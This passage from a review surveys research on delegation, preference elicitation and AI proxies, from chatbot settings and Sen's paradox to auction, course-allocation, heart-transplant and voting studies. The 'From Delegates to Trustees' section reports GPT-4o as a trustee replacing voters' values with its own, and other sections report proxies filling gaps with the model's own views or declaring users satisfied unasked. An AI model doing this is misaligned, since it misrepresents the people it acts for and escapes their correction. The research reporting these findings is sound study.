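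### Settings for users and communities

Crawford and Sobel modelled communication in general, and Dessein used their approach to study organisations. Extending the results to a chatbot's users requires further assumptions. In the easiest case, only the user's own interests are at stake, so the bias *b* is 0 and letting users choose loses nothing.

For the 100 people divided over cautious and permissive rules, a majority vote produced welfare of about 26, and the better option would have produced about 74. If each person picks her own rule, welfare is 75. Nobody has to say how strongly she feels, and the official doesn't have to put people's feelings on a common scale.

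Users still have to learn their options and change their settings, and many won't. If everyone starts at a level of 0.5 and a random fifth of users move to their best level, the average loss falls only from 0.083 to 0.067.

A community could choose for its members. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for a "right to AI", under which communities would help set an AI system's objectives and acceptable risks. One of their reasons, similar to Hayek's, is that they expect local people to know things that experts overlook. They also appeal to democratic legitimacy and warn that consulting people without giving them power can be "participation-washing".

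The information argument is weaker for a community than for a person, because a community has to find out what its own members want. Suppose users' best levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If they form ten communities, each covering a tenth of the range and adopting its members' average, the average loss is 0.0008. If every community is as mixed as the whole population, the loss is 0.083, the same as with one rule for everybody. Towns and countries fall between these two cases, and on many questions are probably closer to the second.

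The system must also be able to do what its users choose. Park describes three levels of control: a vendor trains the system, an organisation configures it and a user writes the requests. The organisation and the user can change the system's recommendations only within the range that the vendor's training allows. Park uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the distance between two patterns of behaviour. Bringing a model to an even split between two options requires a shift of 0.51 if it recommends option B 90% of the time, and 2.76 if it recommends B 99.9% of the time. In Park's experiments, an open model was much less able to change its recommendation after alignment training than before. A hospital could therefore have the formal right to set its chatbot's rules but little ability to change what the chatbot recommends.

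Park and Dixon (2026) both consider organisations that hand judgement to an AI system. Dixon's *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* treats the handover as a matter of degree. The final decision is a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an independently checked process, and the weight changes with evidence about the AI's reliability. Neither Park nor Dixon tests the reverse case, in which users are given authority over an AI system.

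### Dividing authority by subject

An official could also give different groups authority over different subjects, so that doctors set the rules for medical answers and teachers set the rules for homework. Deimen (2023) finds that it may be better to let the better-informed of two divisions decide, even if the other has more at stake.

The hospital model illustrates why. Suppose patients' interests count for 70% of the total and doctors' for 30%, the patients want *ω*, and the doctors know *ω* but want *ω* + *b*. If the doctors decide, the weighted loss is 0.7*b*<sup>2</sup>. If the patients decide without any information, it is 1/12 + 0.3*b*<sup>2</sup>. It is therefore better to let the doctors decide when *b* is below about 0.46, which is a large bias on a scale from 0 to 1.

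In *Strategic control and strategic communication*, Alonso (2009) concludes that sharing control can be worthwhile when two activities are complementary, because an agent who controls one communicates better about the other. Detailed medical answers and follow-up questions might be complementary, since each makes the other more useful. When activities are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse and is never the best choice. Warnings and refusals could be substitutes, because a chatbot that refuses more requests needs fewer warnings.

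Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek show that decentralisation can be better than central control even when coordination is extremely important. In their model, a greater need for coordination makes managers more open with each other but less open with headquarters. The same could apply to two chatbots that must give consistent advice.

### Effects on strangers and decisions for everyone

A user who chooses permissive rules may not bear the consequences. If his choice is slightly less cautious than would be best for everybody, the gap corresponds to *b*, and a minimum level of caution corresponds to the cap. But squared losses describe rare disasters poorly. Suppose a permissive setting is worth $10 a year to each of a million users. If one user does more than $10 million of damage with it, that outweighs the whole year's gain. People who might be harmed could in principle pay users to be careful,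 but they often don't know they are at risk, and the usual obstacles to bargaining also apply.

When one outcome applies to everyone, no single person knows all the relevant values. Of the three neighbours choosing between cash and AI access, only the clinic owner would pick access, the option with the higher welfare. An official who could identify the right person would already know the answer. If the official picked one of the three at random to decide, expected welfare would be about $3,433, compared with $4,300 for access. Handing over a decision that affects many people, such as whether to release a model, means it is made on the values of whoever receives it, while the others' values remain unknown.

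### People who misjudge their own interests

Delegation also relies on people knowing what is good for them. Suppose users try to pick their best level but typically miss by 0.3, as often too high as too low. Their average loss is then 0.090, slightly more than if everyone were given the level 0.5.

Asking can do better here if the official sets each user's level halfway between 0.5 and the level she says is best for her. The average loss then falls to about 0.043, provided that the errors are unrelated to users' true levels. The adjustment works because these users answer honestly, even though they make mistakes. A user who learned of the rule and trusted her own judgement would exaggerate her answer to undo it. The official would also need to know how large people's errors usually are, perhaps from how often they later regret a setting.

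### Sen's liberal paradox

People also care about one another's private choices. In 1970, Amartya Sen showed that letting people decide their own affairs can conflict with what everybody prefers. His example was a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Suppose instead that there is one licence for a chatbot that writes erotica, which A, B or nobody can use. A, a prude, would most like nobody to use it, but would rather use it herself than let B enjoy it. B would most like A to use it, because he thinks it would do her good, but would rather use it himself than see it go to waste.

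| Person | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody uses it | A uses it | B uses it |
| B | A uses it | B uses it | Nobody uses it |

If A and B each have the final say over their own use of the licence, A's preference ranks nobody using it above A using it, and B's ranks B using it above nobody using it. But both prefer A using it to B using it, so every outcome loses to another. Sen proved that no rule can always find an acceptable outcome while respecting unanimous preferences and giving at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each.

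Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can waive their rights. A can foresee that if she declines the licence, B will use it, which is her worst outcome, so she would do better to give up her right to decline. Sen objected that somebody would have to enforce such a deal, since A would be tempted to take the licence and never use it. A chatbot company could easily check her logs, but doing so would intrude on the private sphere that her right was meant to protect.

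Robert Nozick, also in 1974, argued that rights remove options before society ranks what is left. Once A has declined and B has accepted, society has nothing left to decide. Later writers, including Peter Gärdenfors and Robert Sugden, similarly treated rights as permissions to act. This removes the contradiction, but B still ends up with the licence even though both would prefer A to have it.

Another solution Sen suggested is to disregard some preferences when deciding what counts as unanimous. Someone who respects B's rights may not want her distaste for his reading to count. The bargaining proposal that removed preferences about other people's lives from its first round used a similar exclusion.

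These replies require different amounts of information. A can waive her right sensibly only if she knows what B will do. An official who disregards meddlesome preferences has to learn why people want what they want, which is harder than learning how they rank the outcomes. Under Nozick's approach, the official asks nothing and accepts that people will sometimes miss an outcome they would all have preferred.

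## Simulations of AI systems that question people

When an official can't hand a decision over, an AI system might still make it easier to ask people what they value. Such a system is hard to test on real people, because nobody can check its estimates against values that only its users know. Researchers therefore often test it on simulated people whose values they fixed in advance, so they can calculate exactly how much the system's mistakes reduce welfare.

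### An auction run through proxies

*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) studies auctions in which each bidder has an AI proxy built on a language model. Its nine auctions each had three simulated bidders and six items, such as tablets and headphones, or jars of jam.

A language model created each bidder in four steps. It made up a reason for buying and some tastes, revised the text for consistency, put dollar values on a few bundles, and added a procedure for valuing the rest. One bidder, Cecilia, is a digital artist who values an Apple Pencil Pro at $120 and the same pencil with an iPad Air at $720. If two items do the same job, she takes about 20% off their combined price. The model then used each bidder's description to value all 63 possible bundles, and the software ensured that an extra item never lowered a bundle's value. These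 stored values counted as the bidder's true values.

In each round, the proxies bid for bundles and the auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total bid. Each proxy then reports whether its bidder is content with her bundle at the current prices. If she isn't, the proxy revises its bids and the auctioneer tries again.

The baseline proxy uses an older learning method without a language model. When Cecilia is unhappy with her bundle, this proxy asks which bundle she would prefer and what it is worth. It then asks what the bundle would be worth without one of its items, and permanently drops that item if the value is the same. If she names all six items but cares only about the iPad Air and the pencil, the proxy needs about eight questions to find that out. With enough questions, it learns her values exactly.

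Huang and colleagues compared this baseline with three proxies that use a language model.

| Proxy | Interactions with each bidder to reach 75% of the highest welfare |
|---|---|
| Older learning method | 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | About 10 |
| Language model also guesses the values it hasn't asked about | 4 |
| The same, with an opening question in plain language | 2 |

The "five times fewer queries" in the paper's abstract is the drop from ten interactions to two, so the outcomes it calls "approximately efficient" have 75% of the highest welfare. The reduction came from guessing the unasked values and from the opening question, which asks, for example, which electronics the bidder wants and the most she would pay. Letting the model choose the questions barely reduced the number needed.

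To get beyond 75%, the researchers built a hybrid that uses the language model for the first ten rounds and then switches to the older method. After the switch, it reduces the model's guesses by 5% at each step so that real answers gradually replace them. The hybrid kept the fast start and eventually reached the highest welfare. But the older method needed about ten fewer interactions to learn a bidder's values exactly, because the language model wasted some of its questions.

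The guessing proxies also value every bundle separately, which is easy with six items but would take far too many guesses with 20.

### Correcting students' mistakes

Business schools have a similar problem when they assign places on courses. Wharton and Columbia use a system called Course Match, in which students score courses from 0 to 100 and can adjust the score of any pair. In a laboratory experiment by Eric Budish and Judd Kessler, students scored only about half of the 25 courses and adjusted an average of one pair out of 300. About 16% of their choices between two schedules contradicted their own scores.

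*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) simulates students who make mistakes of about this size. In the main test, 100 simulated students forget to score half of the courses, and the scores they do give contain random errors with a standard deviation of 23 points. A separate neural network for each student learns her values from her scores, then presents her with pairs of schedules to compare.

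The system builds a ranked list from a student's answers, using binary search to place each new schedule. Once the student has ranked seven schedules, three more answers are enough to place an eighth.

| Information from each student | Average value of a schedule | Value to the worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| Scores and 10 random comparisons | 79.9 | 42.2 |
| Scores and 10 chosen comparisons | 87.6 | 52.2 |
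| Scores and 20 chosen comparisons | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Scores without mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |

Values are scaled so that 100 is the average when the system knows everyone's full preferences. Mistakes lower the average student's value by almost 20 points, and ten chosen comparisons recover about eight of those points. Random comparisons recover less than one point, so the choice of questions makes a large difference here, unlike in the auction.

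In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer the comparisons instead of the student. Each student gives one written description of what she wants, and the model answers about 300 comparisons for her. This raised the value of her schedule by 19.3% on average compared with using only her scores. In the same simulation, 20 comparisons answered by the student raised it by 14.2%. However, the language model left 26% of students with a worse schedule than they would have had from their scores alone.

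Real students would probably gain less than 19.3%. Another language model wrote the descriptions from each student's complete and correct values, so a student who forgot to score a course could still mention it in her description. A real student might forget it both times. The simulation also gave every course unlimited places, so students never competed for them. When the researchers halved the settings that produce mistakes in the scores, the gain fell to 3.9%, small enough to be due to chance, and 48% of students did worse.

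The language model chose the schedule the student would have chosen in about 72% of comparisons. Soumalias and colleagues prove that, with any accuracy above 50%, a student's true values are among those that fit the noisy answers best. The proof doesn't guarantee that 300 answers are enough to find those values. In simulations, schedules lost 14% of their value when the proxy was 55% accurate and gained only 4% when it was 60% accurate.

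That simulation made errors independent, whereas a real model may repeat the same mistake. If it wrongly predicts that a student dislikes early classes, it can get dozens of comparisons wrong in the same direction. Independent errors at 70% accuracy produced a gain of 26.5%, which is larger than the real model's gain at 72% accuracy. Repeated mistakes could explain the difference, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

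### Guesses in place of questions

All these systems need fewer questions because they start with a prior about what people usually want. A language model can guess from its training text about digital artists that Cecilia would pay more for an iPad than for headphones. The course system's network starts with the student's own scores and the assumption that adding a course doesn't lower a schedule's value.

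A prior also helps a system decide what to ask. Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026), in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two bidders and one item, which could be a block of computing time. The bidders' values are 2 and 1 with a probability of 25%, 4 and 3 with a probability of 35%, or 6 and 5 with a probability of 40%. The auctioneer needs a price at which exactly one of them wants to buy. A price between 5 and 6 is the most likely to work immediately, but if it fails, neither bidder wants to buy and the auctioneer can't tell which of the other two cases applies. Trying the cases in order of likelihood takes 1.85 rounds on average. A first price of 3.5 works only 35% of the time, but if it fails, the auctioneer can tell which case applies from whether both bidders want the item or neither does. The second price therefore always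 works, and the average falls to 1.65 rounds.

In earlier simulated auctions, a method that updated its beliefs about bidders' values took 4.5 rounds on average. A method that only adjusted prices in response to demand took 21.3, even though the researchers had tuned it with hindsight. Paul Tosta and colleagues' system mainly saves computing time, and it took more rounds than the belief-updating method in three of four sets of auctions. Both methods assume that the auctioneer already knows which bundle each bidder wants.

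*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) measures how much a language model's prior helps predict real choices in seven datasets on subjects such as travel and credit cards. The model estimates a person's trade-offs, such as how much a Swiss commuter would pay to save an hour, and the system updates these estimates as it observes her choices. Before the system has seen any of her choices, the prior improves its predictions by 5 to 40 percentage points compared with knowing nothing. By one measure of accuracy, the prior is about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 other people.

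An official designing a scheme for millions of people could therefore get a prior at least as good from a small survey. On most of the datasets, the model also did almost as well when it had no information about the individual, because its prior mostly reflected what people in general want from trains or credit cards. A language model's prior would be more useful to a laboratory sharing a new cluster among its first five users, though there may be little text about what such users want.

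### People with unusual values

A prior based on what most people want is least accurate for people who want something different. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this with two groups that have opposite tastes. Suppose an AI system must make ten yes-or-no choices for each user, and that 80% of users belong to a group that usually wants yes and 20% to a group that usually wants no. Each user departs from their group's usual answer on one choice in ten, on average.

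If the system asks nothing, its best guess is yes every time. It gets one of the ten choices wrong for the average member of the majority and nine wrong for the average member of the minority. If it asks about one choice and applies that answer to the other nine, it gets about 1.6 wrong for the average member of either group.

Now suppose that answering a question burdens a user as much as one wrong choice. The average loss is 2.60 with no questions and 2.62 with one, and further questions raise it. A designer who wants the highest average welfare would therefore ask nothing, although one question would reduce the minority's loss from 9 to 2.62. The same question would raise the majority's loss from 1 to 2.62, so the designer has to decide how much extra loss for the majority is justified to reduce the minority's.

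Giving the system more information about a person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares real people's answers with those of "digital twins", language models that use detailed data about a person to imitate her. The twins relied heavily on demographics even when they had much more information. They were better at ranking people, for instance by how much control each person feels she has, than at predicting individual answers. Ranking might be enough to decide which of two hospitals needs a server more, but it wouldn't show whether either would rather have the money. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models' answers to personality tests often stayed close to the population average, so a low average error could hide poor predictions for people with unusually high or low scores.

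An overconfident prior also takes many questions to correct. Arcanjo and colleagues asked a language model for plausible ranges around its estimates, and had to widen those ranges about 16-fold before the system could learn properly from people's choices. In a standard statistical model, a range 16 times too narrow gives the prior 256 times too much weight, so an unusual person would have to answer 256 times as many questions to shift the estimate by the same amount.

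The designer's assumptions can also determine who gets what. Huang and colleagues' proxies multiply guessed values by 0.75 so that bidders don't overpay. Suppose A tells her proxy that a server is worth $100 to her, while B's proxy correctly guesses that it is worth $120 to him and bids $90. A gets the server, although B values it more. B could object, and his proxy could then ask him for the real value. But the language-model proxies may declare a bidder satisfied without asking him, in which case nobody would notice the mistake.

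### Differences between simulated and real people

Huang and colleagues used the same language model, GPT-4o mini, for the bidders and their proxies. They checked that a Google model gave broadly similar values when it read the same descriptions, but didn't test the proxies on real people. A bidder's answers may be easier to predict when the proxy runs on the same model. *BED-LLM* (2025) tested a method for choosing informative questions on 200 simulated film fans. The method helped most when the questioner and the film fan were different kinds of model. This may be because careful questions are less necessary when both share the same assumptions.

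A simulated bidder also knows exactly what she wants. When Cecilia's proxy asks its opening question, she replies that she would pay at most $120 for the pencil, a figure already in her description. The auction software stores her values before the first question, so they can't change as she answers. A real person might have no figure in mind, settle on one because of how the proxy worded its question, and choose another a week later. A simulation can include random errors, as the course simulator does, but the designers need experimental data to know how large to make them. They had such data for students' scores but not for written descriptions.

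None of these simulations tests whether people would try to mislead their proxies. In Huang and colleagues' auction, a winner pays the full value that her proxy reports. If Cecilia honestly says the pencil is worth $120 to her, she pays $120 and gains nothing, but if she says $90 and still wins, she gains $30. The course system involves no money, and Soumalias and colleagues argue that honesty is close to the best choice for each student when there are enough students. Huang and colleagues suggest that people might lie less in ordinary language because it is harder to work out which lies would benefit them. But Cecilia's lie is simple, and a proxy that uses her $90 answer to guess her other values would probably underestimate those too.

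## Experiments with human participants

The simulated bidders and students in the last section answered every question, but real people hesitate, contradict themselves and give up. Experiments with them can show how many questions they will answer, how reliable their answers are, and whether AI proxies can predict those answers. Participants in the studies below had little or no stake in their answers, so the results can't show how often people would mislead a proxy when they could benefit from it.

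### Asking what a transplant system should achieve

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people how the United States should allocate donor hearts. US officials already use a weighted score to rank patients for lungs and are considering one for hearts. To help set the weights, they ask people which of two attributes, such as blood type or distance, matters more, all else being equal. Other researchers have asked which of two patients should get a transplant first.

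Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone may want the sickest patients to receive hearts first because she wants fewer deaths on the waiting list. But she can't be expected to work out whether that rule prevents deaths, because the answer depends on how many hearts become available and how long the recipients live. The researchers therefore ask which results she wants from the whole system and use a computer to find a rule that produces them.

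Each query shows two sets of results on six objectives:

- life years gained per donor heart
- one-year survival among patients still waiting
- the share of patients who get a heart within a year
- the transplant rate among patients from poor areas
- the transplant rate among patients who are hard to match for biological reasons
- the average distance a heart travels

In one query, option B had 692 fewer waiting-list deaths a year than option A and 0.7 more life years per heart, but 95 fewer transplants overall and 55 fewer for patients from poor areas. The participant could choose A, B or "too close to call".

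### Six weights

If people may value results in any way, as long as more is never worse, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. The reason is the same as for two people with private lists of the bundles of goods they want, except that these lists contain combinations of objectives. Six objectives give only 20 ways to choose three, but real people could set their thresholds at any level, and every finer level lengthens the lists.

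Zilberstein and colleagues therefore assume that values are linear. After scaling each objective so that more is better, they write a person's value for a set of results *x* as

*w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>6</sub>x<sub>6</sub>*

where the weights sum to 1. The official now has only five numbers to find, because the sixth follows from the others. With *d* objectives and an error of at most *ε* in the weights, any method needs at least on the order of *d* log(1/*ε*) queries. For an error of 0.05, there are roughly 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million, sets of weights to tell apart. Each query has three possible answers, so the minimum is about 14 queries if the omitted constant is 1. In return for this saving, the official has to ignore thresholds. A linear scale treats a rise in survival from 60% to 70% as exactly as good as a rise from 85% to 95%.

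The questioning has two phases. The first works like a binary search. If there were only two objectives, life years with weight *w* and survival with weight 1 − *w*, the algorithm would begin by offering an equal gain in one or the other. A participant who picks life years has a *w* above 0.5. The next query would offer her a choice between a gain in life years and one three times as large in survival, which she would value equally if *w* were 0.75. If she now picks survival, *w* lies between 0.5 and 0.75. With six objectives, the possible weights fill a region in five dimensions, and each query cuts through its centre, in the direction where the algorithm is least certain.

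These cuts shrink the region quickly at first but can stall, and nobody has proved a limit on how many are needed, so the algorithm switches to a sieve after at most 30 queries. The algorithm lists millions of hypothetical results, built so that a person's favourite has nearly the same proportions as her weights, and drops those that the first phase has ruled out. She then sorts a small random sample from the list by comparing pairs. Her order implies the answers to many comparisons she never made. For instance, if she prefers P to Q, and R differs from P in the same way as Q does but twice as much, she must also prefer P to R. Each round removes at least half of the list on average, and the expected total is at most of order *d*<sup>2</sup>(log(1/*ε*))<sup>2</sup> log(*d* log(1/*ε*)) queries, plus the first 30.

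In simulations with six objectives, random questions had not reached the target accuracy after 250 queries. The sieve alone needed more than 100 queries at high accuracy, the cuts alone needed up to about 50, and the combination needed fewer than either. An algorithm published in 2024 needed about as many queries as the combination, but the combination's errors were 30% smaller when the simulated answers were noisy.

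### Twenty-six participants

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the questioning. Fourteen had doctorates, and 15 lived in the Northeast of the United States. The 26 answered between 17 and 74 queries each, about 40 on average. Another 22 people quit after about eight queries on average, and the researchers excluded them, so the results omit nearly half of those who started. That would be a serious problem in a scheme meant to give everyone a say. The participants had nothing personal at stake, since their answers affected only a simulated policy.

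On average, participants gave life years a weight of 0.37 and survival on the waiting list 0.28. The other four weights averaged between 0.04 and 0.12. Opinions varied a good deal. For example, the weight on transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16.

To check the weights, Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant ten more randomly chosen queries. Each person's own weights predicted 76% of these answers, or 80% excluding answers of "too close to call". Most mistakes were on close pairs. Accuracy rises to 91% if a prediction also counts as correct when the weights put the rejected option ahead by at most 0.1.

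Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing. The researchers gave these explanations, along with all of each participant's earlier answers, to three language models, which could in principle pick up thresholds and principles that a linear formula misses. The formula predicted 82.3% of the 13 people's check answers. The best result from a language model was 79.2%, when the model was also given the person's weights. Without the weights, the models predicted between 65% and 73%. The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four of 130 answers, so the formula may not be better. But nothing in the language models' results suggests that the explanations contained much that the comparisons had missed.

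### What "best" means in the result

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and looked for an allocation policy that scores well under the averaged weights. They first computed the best allocation for January to March 2019 with full knowledge of which donors and patients would appear. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge and tested it on the rest of the year.

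| Simulated result, April to December 2019 | Current rules | Most life years first | Optimized policy | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, patients hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
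| Average miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score on the elicited weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Score as a share of the best | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Survival among patients still waiting was about 87% under all four policies. The current rules achieve 66% of the best possible score and the optimized policy 95%, with the score based on the average of 26 people's weights. The doctors and officials who wrote the current rules weren't trying to maximize that score. People who cared mainly about how far hearts travel would rank the current rules above the optimized policy.

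Elicitation also accounts for only part of the improvement from 0.66 to 0.95. A policy that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most life years reaches 0.92 without asking anyone any questions. That is about nine tenths of the optimized policy's gain over the current rules, measured on the study's scale, which runs from 5 to 22 life years. The questions mostly added protection for disadvantaged patients. Compared with the life-years policy, the optimized policy gives up about a tenth of a life year per heart and raises the transplant rate among patients from poor areas by more than five percentage points.

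The life years are estimates from a statistical model, and the policies use such estimates to choose recipients. If the estimates are too high for some patients, the simulated results will be too favourable to the policies that favour those patients. The ratios also depend on where each scale starts. Adding 0.2 to every policy's score would leave the rankings unchanged but raise the ratio of 0.66 to 0.76.

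### People who contradict themselves

Some of the wrong predictions in the heart study may be due to participants who would have answered differently on another day. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler et al., 2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. They did so more often when they found a decision difficult or took longer over it. The patients were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by answering carelessly, but they also had no reason other than their moral views to prefer one answer to another.

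If the changes are random slips, an official can reduce them by asking again. Suppose each answer has a 15% chance of departing from a person's usual view. Asking three times and taking the majority answer lowers the chance of error to about 6%. This works less well if people remember and repeat their first answer. It doesn't work at all if they have no usual view, or if they have thought about the case and changed their minds. The official can't tell which of these is true from the answers alone.

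People's preferences about their own lives are not much steadier. In Budish and Kessler's experiment, business students contradicted their own scores in about one choice in six. They found it harder to report how much they wanted a course than which of two courses they preferred. The courses were real, but the laboratory schedules didn't decide what the students would study.

Even so, students on the whole preferred their schedules under the new system to those from the points auction that Wharton, their school, then used, and they envied one another less. The mistakes did harm, as they did in the simulations based on this experiment, but not enough to cancel the new system's advantage. A designer should therefore judge a questionnaire by the allocation it leads to, since an error matters only if it changes what somebody gets.

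### Digital twins of Brazilian voters

An AI proxy has to predict answers that its owner never gave. Among these studies, the largest test of this on real people is in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a thesis chapter based on a 2024 article. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to compare pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices, or about 33 each. The exercise had no official force, so volunteers couldn't get a policy they wanted by choosing it.

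The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had the models predict the choices of the other half. The most accurate, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon were right about 70% of the time, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time. All are old models now, and newer ones might do better.

The baseline was a "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing voters always choose proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives always choose proposals from Bolsonaro's. Gudiño-Rosero compared it with the six models on four combinations of voter and programme, and the models were more accurate in 21 of the 24 cases. When left-wing volunteers chose between a proposal from Lula's programme and one that wasn't in it, the rule was right 71% of the time and LLaMA-2 was about 15 percentage points more accurate. The models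 also correctly predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two proposals from the same programme, for which the rule makes no prediction.

But the bundle rule is easy to beat. If voters on both sides prefer clean energy to privatization, a model can learn this from the first half of the volunteers and predict the second half's choices well without learning anything about them as individuals. A harder test would compare the model with a non-AI rule that predicts everyone will pick whichever proposal was more popular in the first half.

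The name "digital twin" also overstates how closely these models represent individuals. They used a volunteer's age, sex, education, location and political leaning, but none of her choices, so two women with the same details would have identical twins, however much they disagreed. The twins can therefore show what is typical of a group, but not a private value that sets one member apart. The heart study's weights came from each person's own answers and did about as well with far simpler mathematics, although the questions were too different for a direct comparison.

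All six models also predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and graduates more accurately than people without a degree, even after the researchers balanced the groups in the training data. If such proxies voted, they would misrepresent some groups more often than others.

The twins were more useful for estimating totals. The researchers calculated how often each proposal won its comparisons and checked how well a small sample could reproduce the figures for all 267 volunteers. The choices of a random 5%, or about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation between proposals. Adding a language model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. When the sample included a quarter of the volunteers, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points. Such predictions could help an official who must choose one policy for everybody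 but can interview very few people. However, the volunteers in this test had chosen to visit a website, and a model that predicts their answers correctly may not do so for a whole country.

### A platform where proxies deliberate

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI proxies take part in discussions while their owners are away. Each proxy interviews its owner and stores what it learns in a text file. It then joins discussions on its own initiative, writes an opinion in its owner's name and ranks proposed consensus statements. The site picks a winner from the rankings. At the time of writing, the site had 159 proxies, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

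Low and colleagues didn't compare these opinions with what the owners would have written themselves, so their main results include no accuracy figure. The indirect evidence they offer isn't encouraging. On a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, opinions that proxies wrote unaided scored 0.745 against others in the same discussion, while those written after an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unaided opinions began with the same four words. Opinions from proxies with more information about their owners were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's.

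The most likely explanation is that the language model filled gaps with its own usual views. The comparison is limited because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who complete an interview may hold more unusual opinions to begin with. But it supports asking the owner a few questions about each topic rather than relying on a general profile.

Owners could correct their proxies at any time, and a weekly email pointed them to a contribution that might misrepresent them. Only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Little was at stake, since one user's interview was about whether bananas are better than blueberries, and nobody has to act on a consensus statement. An official therefore can't treat silence here as approval, and owners with something to lose might check more often.

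The researchers also had two language models judge whether the site's winning statement represented each user better than a summary written in one step, based on the user's profile and opinion. One model chose the winning statement in 62% of clear cases and the other in 93%. When the summary was written with instructions to be specific, they chose the winning statement in 26% and 87% of clear cases. Both models judged the same statements for the same people, so at least one must often have been wrong about what users would prefer, which the researchers could have settled by asking the users.

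### Predicting a vote or improving on it

An accurate prediction may not be what the owner wants. A delegate votes as the owner would, while a trustee votes for what it judges to be good for her. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles using 100 voters whose biographies GPT-4o had invented. No real person took part, so the study doesn't measure how accurately the models predict real people's votes. Its baselines are expert opinion and the votes the language models give when they aren't representing anyone.

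As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter in the biography would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how much each result would be worth to her in the short and the long term, and in one version voted for the option with the higher

*α × short-term value + (1 − α) × long-term value*

On issues where experts largely agree, the trustees moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions was 75% among delegates and almost 100% among trustees that put most weight on the long term. On contested issues, the trustees moved towards the model's own opinion. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Across all contested issues, GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee.

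The first result doesn't show that the trustees used better judgement, because the models' default opinion matched the experts' on every issue with an expert consensus. In both cases, the trustees may have replaced the voter's values with the model's. The shift was largest for Republican and low-income profiles, whose views the model would override most often. In a scheme meant to learn private values, a delegate that is sometimes wrong about its owner is easier to correct than a trustee. The owner can tell the delegate that it misjudged her vote, but she would find it much harder to dispute a trustee's claim about what will be good for her in 30 years.

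### Judging a fair compromise

Even perfect predictions would not settle how to combine them. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked people to choose between the utilitarian sum and the Nash product without naming either. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally sized groups, and picked the "best compromise". Depending on the version, the proposals shortened waits or journeys, lengthened lives or made medical visits cheaper.

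In one scenario, the first proposal saves one group $1 per visit and the other two $101 each, while the second saves all three groups $51 each. The first has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201) because the first saves one group only $1. A third proposal is worse by either measure.

When the rules selected different proposals, participants mostly chose the product rule's. With numbers alone, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum, compared with 33% each for random picking. With charts, 67% to 76% matched the product. Participants preferred the product rule's choice both when a chart showed each proposal as an area, which made the sum easy to see, and when it showed each as a volume, which made the product easy to see.

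The charts also helped people understand the task. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42% of participants without a chart picked it, compared with 64% to 76% of those with one. Many answers based on numbers alone were probably little better than guesses, which is a concern for anyone who plans to show the public tables of figures.

The product also did better than a rule that helps the worst-off group as much as possible, and better than the sum with a penalty for inequality, however large the penalty, wherever the two disagreed. So the result doesn't mean that people simply want equality. Moore and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people chose the highest total over the best result for the worst off. These findings suggest that people will give up some total benefit to keep a group from being left with almost nothing, but won't give up everything else for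 it.

The choice of numbers may have strengthened this effect. In the main set of scenarios, every outcome was 1, 51 or 101, so the losing group often got almost nothing. If each group saved $50 more under both main proposals in the example, the first would still have the larger sum, by the same margin, but it would now have the larger product too. The ranking by product can change in this way because it depends on what counts as getting nothing, just as Nash bargaining depends on the fallback.

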